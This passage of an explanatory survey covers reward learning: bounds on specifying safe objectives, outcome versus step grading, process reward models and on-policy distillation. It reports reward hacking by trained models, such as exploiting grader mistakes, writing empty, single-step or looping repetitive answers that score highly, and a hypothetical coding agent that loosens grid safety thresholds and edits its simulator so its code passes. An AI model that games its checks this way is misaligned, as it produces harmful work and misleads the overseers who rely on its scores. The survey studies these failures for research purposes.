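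The study also found that a more accurate reward model didn't reliably produce a better agent. In one walking task, the predicted rewards followed the true ones closely, but the agent did poorly. In another, agents came close to expert performance even though the predicted rewards matched the true ones only weakly. A demonstration may help an agent behave well without revealing the true score of every situation. Judging feedback by how many bits it provides about the reward function can therefore overrate feedback that settles details the agent never needs.

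### What people choose to mention

Words can avoid some of the limits of comparisons because the person chooses what to comment on. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a robot showed a person one movement and learned from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The robot had first trained on pairs of movements with sentences describing how they differed. It learned to represent each movement as a point and each sentence as a direction, so adding a remark to a movement gives an imaginary, improved movement.

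The robot infers from each remark that the person prefers the improved movement to the original, which gives at most 1 bit, as in any comparison. It also infers that the person prefers the improved movement to those that other remarks would have produced, since they could have asked for greater speed but mentioned the stove. If people can ask for more or less of each of three features, there are six possible requests, so a remark can give up to 2.6 bits. In simulations, using both inferences worked better than using either alone.

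Ten people taught a real robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. They gave 20 answers by comparing two movements and 20 by commenting on one in words. Their survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for the language method, and each answer took 11.3% less time, even with typing, because they had only one movement to watch. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and only six said the same of language. Ratings of the language-taught robot dipped between the fifth and tenth answers, which may be chance in such a small group. The robot could use the comments only because the researchers had already taught it what such comments meant, and they warn that it may not understand comments about objects missing from its training data.

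### How many bits a safe objective needs

Three bits are enough to identify which of eight possible goals a tea robot should pursue. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that specifying a safe objective for a very capable agent may take an impractical number of bits. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards passing scores in a simulator and fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then change the simulator so that its code still passes. This risks a catastrophic blackout. The operator could forbid this trick but could not list every such trick in advance. An incompetent agent would be safer because nobody would accept its code.

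The argument rests on a lower bound. Let r* be what the designer really wants and r̂ the objective that the agent maximises. If the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold V, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/α) × KL(V ‖ v)

The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v, where v is slightly more than the true reward the agent would earn by maximising an objective unrelated to anyone's wishes. When safe outcomes are rare, v is tiny and the KL term is large, because it takes many bits to single out a safe outcome. α is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to cover many alternatives. If only one outcome in a million turns out to be achievable, the objective has to cover about a million safe ones.

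With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If α is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits about what the designer wants, which is less than the ceiling of 5.3 million bits for the verdicts that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. In their example, an outcome is a full record of everything the coding agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and they suggest that the objective may need millions or billions of outcomes. The case that the objective needs impractically many bits depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

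The bound also relies on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the objective scores only outcomes, not how the agent acts.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the best possible way to maximise the objective.
- Knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and the values are unrelated to which outcomes are achievable.
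- An agent that knows nothing does little harm, while one that skilfully maximises an arbitrary objective does a great deal.

The least realistic of these assumptions is that outcomes are independent. The three-word rule "don't injure anyone" settles the value of a great many outcomes. In a second version of the theorem, outcomes form known clusters, and all outcomes in a cluster have the same value. The team argues that clustering barely helps, because a cluster may be no easier to achieve than a single outcome. That holds only if all the outcomes in a cluster are achievable in the same circumstances, which seems unlikely for broad clusters. If the agent could nearly always reach some outcome in one of the clusters, α would be close to 1, and the bound in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 4.

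Where the assumptions do hold, richer feedback reduces the number of answers needed only by a constant factor. Processing feedback can't add information to it, so supplying 4 million bits would take at least 4 million perfect comparisons, or about 14 million from people who are right 80% of the time. It would take about 1.4 million demonstrations at 2.75 bits each. If the true requirement is a million times larger, people could not feasibly provide enough of either.

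The team sees two ways around the problem. One is to limit how hard the agent pursues its objective, for example by keeping it close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early. They prove that, under a mild condition, an agent limited in this way and given even a tiny amount of information about the designer's wishes can do better than an agent that knows nothing. However, a limited agent also achieves less.

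The other option is to keep giving feedback while the agent works, which the theorem doesn't cover. The designer would no longer have to plan for a million situations that never arise, because the agent could ask about the outcomes it is considering. The team leaves open whether this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If it is, the timing of an answer could matter more than how many bits it contains. A "no" to loosening the thresholds carries at most one bit, but it arrives when the agent is about to loosen them.

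## Whether grading each step teaches more than grading the result

Grading each step of an attempt can teach an agent more than grading only the result, because step grades arrive sooner and show which part went wrong. For the hidden chain of five reasoning steps, being told which step was the first wrong one cut the search from 100,000 chains to about 50. But someone has to produce the step grades, and an agent can sometimes work out what each step is worth from the final scores alone.

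### Working out step values from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each with H steps. One agent sees the reward for every step, and the other sees only the attempt's score, which is the sum of those rewards. The second agent may need more attempts, but the paper proves that the number of extra attempts grows only polynomially with H (like H³, for example), not exponentially (like 10^H).

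Their method turns totals into step rewards:

1. Take half of the recorded attempts and find the step values whose sums come closest to the recorded scores.
2. Use these values to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
3. Train on that second half with any algorithm that expects step rewards.

The guarantee depends on coverage, which is how well the recorded attempts represent what a new policy would do. For each combination of state and action, we can divide the probability that the new policy reaches it by the probability that the old policy, which made the recordings, did. The largest of these ratios is the state-action coverage coefficient, C. If C is small, the recordings contain plenty of examples of everything the new policy does. The largest ratio for entire attempts is the whole-attempt coefficient, which can be exponentially larger than C.

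Suppose an agent picks one of 10 options at each of 5 steps, and the value of an option doesn't depend on earlier choices. The old policy picked at random, and the new one always makes the same five choices. It makes each of those choices 10 times as often as the old policy did, so C is 10. But the old policy produced that sequence once in 100,000 attempts, so the whole-attempt coefficient is 100,000.

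Researchers had commonly assumed that learning from totals depends on the larger coefficient. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller one is enough. If the fit uses n attempts and chooses among N candidate sets of step values, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the new policy's predicted score is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(N/δ) / n)

With C and N unchanged, doubling the number of steps therefore takes up to eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy.

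The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. Suppose the fitted values are 0.3 too high for one option at step 1 and 0.3 too low for one at step 2. A recorded attempt that combines the two has the right total, which hides the mistake, but the new policy might combine the first option with something else. However, what happens after a state depends only on that state, so recorded attempts that pass through a frequently visited state combine different ways of reaching it with different ways of continuing. If the errors before the state varied, the errors after it couldn't cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. The accumulated error at such a state must therefore be nearly the same however the agent got there.

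The large errors that remain after this are harmless. For example, if every option at step 1 is overrated by 0.3 and every option at step 2 is underrated by 0.3, the errors cancel because every attempt includes one option from each step. States that the old policy rarely visited may still have inaccurate values, but the new policy visits them at most C times as often as the old one did.

Jia and colleagues conclude that if grading each step works better in practice, the cause is probably the learning algorithm rather than a lack of information in the scores. GRPO is consistent with this explanation because it does not estimate a separate value for each step.

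The theorem is less helpful for language models, though, because their state is all the text so far, which an agent can reach in only one way. State-action coverage is then essentially no better than whole-attempt coverage, as the team acknowledges. But a decent pass rate can keep even the whole-attempt coefficient small. If a model solves the programming puzzle 25% of the time, a policy that wrote only its passing programs, in the same proportions, would write each of them four times as often. The coefficient would then be 4, whereas at a pass rate of one in 100,000 it would be 100,000.

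### When the agent has to explore

An agent that makes its own attempts can go looking for what the recordings lack. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that final scores are nearly as good as step rewards here too, provided the task has low "coverability". This is the smallest coverage coefficient that any single distribution of data could achieve for all the policies under consideration. The number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best possible score grows roughly like

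coverability × d × H³ / ε²

where d reflects the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. That is within a factor of about H of the guarantee for a standard algorithm that sees step rewards.

The obvious approach of fitting step values first and then exploring based on them can fail completely, because a wrong fit may keep sending the agent to places where it learns nothing new, so it never discovers the mistake. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues fits the rewards and the long-run values together and, among combinations that match the data well, favours those that predict the most reward. This calculation is hard in general, but they give a simpler version for tasks in which each action has only one possible effect, such as adding a token to a text.

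Without low coverability, learning from totals can take far more episodes than learning from step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the agent already knows how its actions change the state and must learn only a d-dimensional reward function. About d²/ε² episodes are enough with step rewards, but with totals alone, any algorithm needs at least on the order of e^(cd) episodes, for some fixed constant c, to have a 75% chance of coming within 0.1 of the best score. Doubling d therefore quadruples the number of episodes that is enough with step rewards, but squares the minimum needed with totals.

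These tasks have too many possible actions for any practical amount of data to cover. An agent with step rewards can still learn because the reward at each step follows a simple pattern, which lets it predict the value of actions it hasn't tried. Adding the rewards together can destroy that pattern. For instance, the first reward might rise as an action gets closer to the best one while the second falls by the same amount, so the total stays flat until the action is almost exactly right. This construction is a worst case, and the proof doesn't imply that ordinary tasks are like this.

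### Sums and verdicts

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, ask how much it helps to grade more often. They divide each episode of H steps into m equal segments and grade the agent at the end of each. In one version, the grade is the sum of the rewards in the segment, plus noise. In the other, it is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the probability of a thumbs-up is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is the segment's total reward. In both versions, the agent tries to maximize its total reward over the episode.

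With thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, the bound on the agent's regret contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward a single step can give. For 100 steps and an r_max of 0.5, this factor is about 72 billion with one grade per episode and 3.5 with 20 grades. Du and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. The cause is that long segments have extreme totals. An episode worth 50 points and one worth 40 both get a thumbs-up practically every time, and the agent can't tell which was better. Segments worth 1 point and 0.5 points get a thumbs-up 73% and 62% of the time, a difference that the agent can detect after a modest number of attempts.

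With sums, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments give more observations, but each one covers fewer steps. These effects cancel when predicting the total for an episode, which is all the agent needs to do. In simulations with 100-step episodes, regret under thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1, while regret under sums barely changed. The test with sums used only three states and five actions. The theory also allows for a moderate benefit from more segments, because the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that depends on the number of states and actions.

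The task with 5 steps and 10 options shows the same contrast without any noise. If the score is the sum of the five step values, the agent can try one sequence and then change one choice at a time. There are 9 alternatives at each step, so after 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 episodes the agent knows how much each one changes the score and can calculate the score of all 100,000 sequences. If it saw each step's value separately, it would need only 10 episodes, because each could test a new option at every step. If the score is all-or-nothing, as for the hidden chain, the search may take up to 100,000 episodes.

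| Kind of grade | Episodes with one grade for the whole sequence | Episodes with a grade for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the choices, added up | 46 | 10 |
| Right or wrong | Up to 100,000 | Up to 10 |

Improving one step raises a score that adds up the steps by the same amount however many other steps there are, but it may not change a pass-or-fail grade unless the other steps are already right. Rewards for mathematics and programming are mostly pass or fail, so grading each step can help a lot on these tasks.

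The theorem of Jia and colleagues compares two ways of reporting the same reward, whereas most step grades in practice come from a separate judge. The difference matters under the all-or-nothing score. Their step rewards are never negative, so if a chain with one mistake must total 0, every reward before the last step must also be 0, because any chain can still go wrong later. An agent that sees these step rewards therefore learns no more than one that sees only the total, while a teacher who points out that step 2 is wrong adds information that the rewards don't contain.

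### Training a model to grade steps

For written reasoning, that judge is usually a process reward model, which reads a solution and estimates whether each step is correct. The best-known test of the idea is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a version of GPT-4 to solve competition-style maths problems, writing one step per line. People then marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, mostly stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

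A second model learned to predict the label at the end of each step. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with five steps at 95% each scores 77%, and lowering one of those steps to 10% reduces the score to 8%.

Labels were expensive, so the team mostly asked people to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current grader. The grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

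To test the grader, the team had it choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. It scored 78.2%, beating a model trained only on whether final answers were right, and its lead widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from exams newer than the training data, with 100 solutions per question, the grader scored 72.9%, the other model scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

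The two large models had trained on different solutions, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of step labels. The team repeated the comparison with small models and identical solutions, using the large grader in place of people. Step labels again worked better, at every amount of data. Some of the gap was due to right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The large grader can mark these down, and its pass-or-fail labels worked noticeably better than labels from checking the final answer. Step labels also give the location of the first mistake. If the mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location adds 3.3 bits of information to the verdict.

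Lightman and colleagues argued that step grades were also safer, because they reward reasoning that people endorse instead of any reasoning that reaches the right result. But they never trained the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so although their experiments show that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, they don't show that an agent learns faster from that judge's grades. They also report that Uesato and colleagues compared step labels with result labels on grade-school maths in 2022 and found similar final error rates, although step labels achieved them with less data.

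Developers have since automated much of the labelling. To grade a step, they let a model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Grading ten steps with eight continuations each would mean checking the final answers of 80 extra attempts. Because a model can recover from a wrong step, the grade measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct.

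Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a model with the sum of such success rates can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two methods, so it starts with a 45% chance of success. Method A succeeds 80% of the time whatever the model does next. Method B has a success rate of only 10% after its first step, because the model usually gets the second step wrong, but a careful second step makes success certain. Adding the rates after each step gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for A and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for a careful B, so training would favour the worse method. Rewarding each step's advantage, which here is the change in the success rate, fixes this by giving 0.35 for A and −0.35 + 0.9 = 0.55 for a careful B. The changes always add up to the final rate minus the starting rate, so maximising their sum also maximises success.

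### How agents exploit step grades

A grader that chooses among finished solutions has a fixed set of candidates, but an agent trained on its grades changes in whatever way raises them, including by exploiting the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as one reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether to grade steps or results. The other reasons it gives are that retraining such models takes a lot of computing and complicates the training.

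DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists further reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define (a problem that grading single tokens avoids), and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek did use learned models to score helpfulness and safety, but it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek distrusted learned graders in general, so its decision to drop process reward models is weaker evidence against grading steps than people sometimes assume.

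*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed this danger by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1 while fewer than 4% of the answers were right. The problems were probably too hard for a model that small under any kind of training, so the low accuracy alone proves little. The grader's nearly perfect scores for wrong solutions are a more serious problem. About 43% of the rise in reward came from changes in style.

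Agents can also exploit the way a trainer combines the grades. In *Stop Summation* (2025), some agents learned to write their whole answer as one step, and others wrote no steps at all. The single-step answers appeared when the trainer compared each step's grade with the average for other answers, which penalised answers with more steps. In another run, which doubled the step rewards, training collapsed at iteration 365.

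Adding up step rewards can create the same incentive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which a step's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This reward is never above zero, so an agent can raise its total by merging steps. Ten steps at 95% each total −0.51, while a single step at 95% gets −0.05. If the reward were the probability itself, ten steps would total 9.5 and one would get 0.95, so the agent would gain by adding unnecessary steps.

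Better graders may only delay reward hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports training an agent against a grader that had learned from step labels and against another that had learned without them. With the label-trained grader, the agent ended up writing empty or nonsensical answers that still earned high grades. Reward hacking began substantially later with the label-free grader, but the agent eventually wrote only one step and stopped.

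*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents. The grades kept rising on validation data while the true success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to the agent drifting too far from the attempts on which the grader was trained, and to there being too few of those attempts (10,000). This is the coverage problem again, since the grader learned from an older policy's attempts, which represent the agent less and less well as it changes. Fresh training data for the grader should help, but it requires the extra work that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

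### Step grades alongside verdicts

Work from 2026 mostly tries to combine step grades with outcome checks. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the challenge as adding step grades to GRPO without losing the reliability of outcome checks. According to the textbook, frequent rewards are not automatically better, and mixed rewards are hard to calibrate and may conflict.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent trained on both step grades and outcomes scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, beating an agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent's choices became less varied, with their entropy falling to about 0.12 after 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising. With step grades, the entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept climbing. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three tries also grew with step grades,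 but did not change with outcome-only training. This is direct evidence that step grades can help an agent learn, but if the benefit came from keeping the agent's behaviour varied, a trainer might get some of it by encouraging variety directly.

In some fields, step grades can also reward a goal that grading the result misses. A model can give the right diagnosis while ignoring the evidence, and a check of the final answer would not show this. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence and reasoning from it. A judge model marks each step against a rubric, for instance on whether the model appraised and applied what it had just retrieved. Training then favours steps that meet the rubric better than other steps taken in a similar situation.

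An agent trained with a "process reward" can't always tell which step was wrong. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) counts a step as correct if its calculation matches the expected one, and uses the share of correct steps as the attempt's process reward. This is partial credit, like scoring a program by the share of tests it passes, so the agent still gets one number for the whole attempt.

### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

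Models may be able to learn to grade steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge solutions that other models had written. The judge writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or not, and then predicts whether the final result is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote about the steps. GRPO then reinforces or discourages the entire response. A judge that spots a bad step is more likely to predict the result correctly, so training should reinforce careful checking even though nobody grades the checks.

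Using about 3,200 attempts, each with a single label for its result, the team raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The best previously published process reward model in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79 without special training, and only OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher than the Qwen model, at 87.9. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5, though it was a different and older model.

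At most one bit per label, the results supplied no more than about 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. This fits Millidge's argument that a few relevant bits can go a long way when a model already has most of the ability. Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning reveals about which steps are valid:

information about the steps ≥ H(result | first reading) − H(error rate) − H(result | steps, first reading)

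The "first reading" is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason. The last term is the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the validity of every step were known. Suppose the first reading leaves two possible results equally likely, the trained judge is wrong 10% of the time, and the steps fully determine the result. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

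That is too little to explain the scores. If half of the solutions are correct and the first mistake in the others is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, identifying whether and where a solution first goes wrong takes 2.7 bits on average, and the bound can never exceed 1 bit. The model must already be fairly good at checking steps. The experiments support this. An older Qwen model quickly got better at predicting results, but its step marks improved only briefly and then got worse, probably because it had found a shortcut. When a model gave its marks without writing any reasoning, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

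The method also transferred less well to agents that use tools. Accuracy at finding the first bad action rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and for one model it fell on one of the four benchmarks. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or didn't gather enough evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

Fan and colleagues tested the judge on finished attempts and didn't use its marks to train an agent, so agents might still learn to exploit them. Better step marks also helped only slightly when the judge had to choose the best of eight solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model's choices were right 72.8% of the time before this training and 73.3% afterwards.

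## Grading every word of an attempt with a stronger model

A process reward model has to be trained to recognise correct steps, usually from labels. In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher model grades every token the student writes, so no separate grader has to be trained. Any model can be the teacher if the trainer can read its probabilities.

### From probabilities to advantages

One round of training goes like this:

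1. The student writes an attempt, and the trainer records the probability the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens after the same text. It can do this for the whole attempt in one pass, without writing anything.
3. The trainer takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and uses it as the token's advantage.
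4. A policy-gradient update applies these advantages in the usual way.

For each token, the advantage is

A = ln π_teacher(token | text so far) − ln π_student(token | text so far)

Suppose the student reaches line 73 of the programming puzzle and writes two tokens. The first is a variable name. The student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, so its advantage is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. The second token begins the faulty division. The student gave it 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, so its advantage is ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. With a pass-or-fail reward and one success in a group of four, both tokens would have received an advantage of −0.25.

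If the only alternative was a safe division, to which the student gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.9, the advantage of that alternative is 1.50. The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.2 × 1.50 − 0.8 × 2.08, or −1.36. As Lambert shows in *Lecture 7*, this average is always minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it can't be positive.

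The student writes the attempts because it needs to learn in the situations it will face. If it only copies the teacher's texts, an early mistake puts it in a situation its training never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Lambert borrows an analysis from research on imitation, in which a student with an error rate of ε in the teacher's situations can have a loss that grows like εL² over L steps, while training in its own situations reduces this to εL. At one error per thousand steps and 100 steps, ignoring constants, that is 10 against 0.1. He treats the result as an analogy for language models, since their losses compare probabilities rather than count wrong actions.

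In an example from Thinking Machines, a small Qwen model answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the small model treated the question as pure arithmetic. A much larger Qwen model, which gets the question right, penalised the tokens that began the phrases that led to the error. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the earlier reasoning.

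The final answer escapes a penalty because each token's advantage ignores the rest of the attempt. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that this biases the update relative to one that matches the two models over whole attempts. Including later tokens in each token's advantage removes the bias but adds noise. The worst-case variance then grows with the fourth power of the attempt's length instead of the square, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16 instead of 4. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement.

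### What the speed-up measures

The best-known results come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on text generated by larger models and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming tasks.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
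|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the computing, but the distilled student had help from stronger models. The teachers in the Qwen3 project had 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and scored 81.4% and 85.7% on AIME 2024. The larger teacher's score had risen from 70.1% to 85.1% through 170 steps of its own reinforcement learning, and the 1,800 hours for distillation don't include that training.

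Thinking Machines ran a more controlled test in which the teacher was no larger than the student. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The team reports that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computing. Computing fell by more than the number of steps because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and fewer attempts per step.

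This test measures how much computing it takes to transfer a solution that has already been found. Reinforcement learning had to discover which ways of reasoning led to right answers, and the teacher's probabilities then contained the result. Someone who wants one good model and has no teacher must run both stages. The second stage takes 50 to 100 times less computing than the first, so it adds 1% or 2% to the computing they need and saves nothing. Similarly, someone who has opened the 20-switch lock can pass on the solution in 20 bits, though finding it took about a million attempts.

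The company gives a similar explanation. It describes reinforcement learning as a search through strategies that spends most of its computing on making attempts and working out what caused their results, and little on updating the model. The agent finds a better strategy by luck and then builds on it. Distillation skips the intermediate strategies and teaches only the last one. The company compares this to science, where a discovery can take years to make but is much easier to explain afterwards.

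It also concludes that dense rewards could make learning about ten times more efficient in general. The experiment supports this less well, because the grades were more numerous than verdicts and also came from a model that already knew how to solve the problems. A fair test of density would keep the source fixed, for example by having the same teacher grade one student token by token and give another only the total for each attempt. Fu and colleagues did something close to this in a small simulated task, where training became noisier and less stable the more each update depended on later grades. That suggests local grades have some value of their own, though the task was far simpler than writing a proof or a program.

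A fair comparison of compute would start both methods from the same model and count the teacher's training as well as its grading. The saving from distillation then depends on how many students share the teacher. If distilling a student takes a fiftieth of the compute of a reinforcement learning run, training one teacher and distilling it into ten students takes as much compute as 1.2 runs, compared with ten runs to train the students separately. The Qwen team distilled six smaller models from two large ones that it wanted to release anyway, so distillation did save it compute.

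A second experiment shows how much the grades contain beyond the right answer. Thinking Machines trained a student on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step, and the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME. Right-or-wrong verdicts on one problem can reveal only its answer, however many attempts the student makes, and repeated training on them often leads a model to memorise that answer. The teacher's grades also depend on how the teacher reasons, which is useful on other problems.

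### Searching with a small model

The search can take less compute if a small model does it. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and transferred what it had learned to a larger one. Ordinary distillation fails here. Copying the small teacher, which scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, lowered their 7-billion-parameter student's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

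Their solution compares the teacher with its own earlier self:

reward for a token = ln π_after(token | text so far) − ln π_before(token | text so far)

Here "before" and "after" refer to the small model before and after its reinforcement learning. Suppose that training raised the small model's probability of checking a result from 10% to 30%, while the larger model checks 50% of the time. Ordinary distillation gives checking an advantage of ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, which teaches the larger model to check less. The new formula gives ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, which teaches it to check more.

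The formula has a mathematical justification. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For the best possible policy,

ln(π_after / π_before) = r/β − a constant for each task

so the change in a model's probabilities reveals the reward that trained it, up to scale and a constant. A real training run only approximates the best policy, so the recovered reward is approximate too.

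With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 63.1% on AIME 2024, and a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Feng and colleagues report that 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for the small model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. The transfer took another 4 hours on 8 GPUs. Training the small model and then transferring therefore used about 5,150 GPU hours, compared with about 10,240 for training the 7-billion-parameter model directly, and it also produced the better model.

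Once the search is counted, the method halves the compute, mostly because it searches with a smaller model. Dense grades are still essential, since they let the transfer use almost no compute. But with attempts of 6,000 tokens, the average score on two AIME exams was 45.6%, compared with 48.8% for attempts of 2,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small models' judgments become unreliable late in a long attempt. They also found that a higher reward from the formula didn't reliably mean better answers.

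### How a student can exploit its teacher

The teacher's signal can mislead the student when the teacher is wrong. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out that the formula contains only the two models' probabilities and no measure of correctness. Thinking Machines called the signal "unhackable" because a student close to its teacher is, by definition, producing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that relying on the teacher's probabilities can hurt. The teacher may assign high probability to a plausible wrong solution, and the student then gets no push away from it. Or the student may solve a problem correctly in a way the teacher would rarely choose, and training then makes that method less likely.

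A more surprising failure occurs when the student writes something the teacher never would. Fu and colleagues show a student repeating the same text in a loop while the teacher keeps giving the repeated tokens high probabilities, because after several repetitions another one is the most likely continuation. The two models then almost agree, so the penalty almost vanishes. They disagree more on ordinary reasoning, which gets a negative advantage on average, so a loop can score better than a real attempt at the problem.

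*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run that failed because the teacher gave high grades to long, repetitive answers. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter one with no earlier training on worked solutions. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers on three AIME exams hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's. The training curves looked normal throughout because the student was learning to write answers that the teacher graded highly. Before training began, the student's highest-graded answers were already its longest and most repetitive, and almost none were correct.

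Accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. Larger teachers, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, did hardly any better. With the original teacher, ignoring every attempt that hit the length limit raised the average score on four maths tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though about nine in ten attempts ended up contributing nothing. A student that first trained on worked solutions avoided the loops and reached 16.4%, partly because it started with a higher score.

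Even a good teacher can give bad feedback when the student's attempt starts with a mistake. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) finds that a capable student trained only on problems it got wrong moved closer to the teacher but became less accurate on other problems. The teacher had to continue from the student's mistake, and a likely continuation of a mistaken argument is often more of the same, as in the ice cube example. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) finds that a teacher's predictions after a wrong start split between two competing kinds of continuation, which makes its grades less reliable.

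These results suggest choosing a teacher by how well it grades rather than how well it solves problems. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested was the one that failed. Success was predicted by whether the teacher's grades separated the student's right attempts from its wrong ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether the student learns to solve anything new. The Qwen team let each model try every AIME problem 64 times and measured the share it solved at least once. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 one. Each year has 30 problems, so each increase is a single problem. Cui and colleagues allowed 256 attempts per problem, then gave the untrained student 768 more at any problem that only the trained one had solved. After checking the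 solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. But their teachers in this test were reward-trained versions of the student and probably had few abilities it lacked, so a larger teacher might teach the student more.

### Checking the teacher against the verdict

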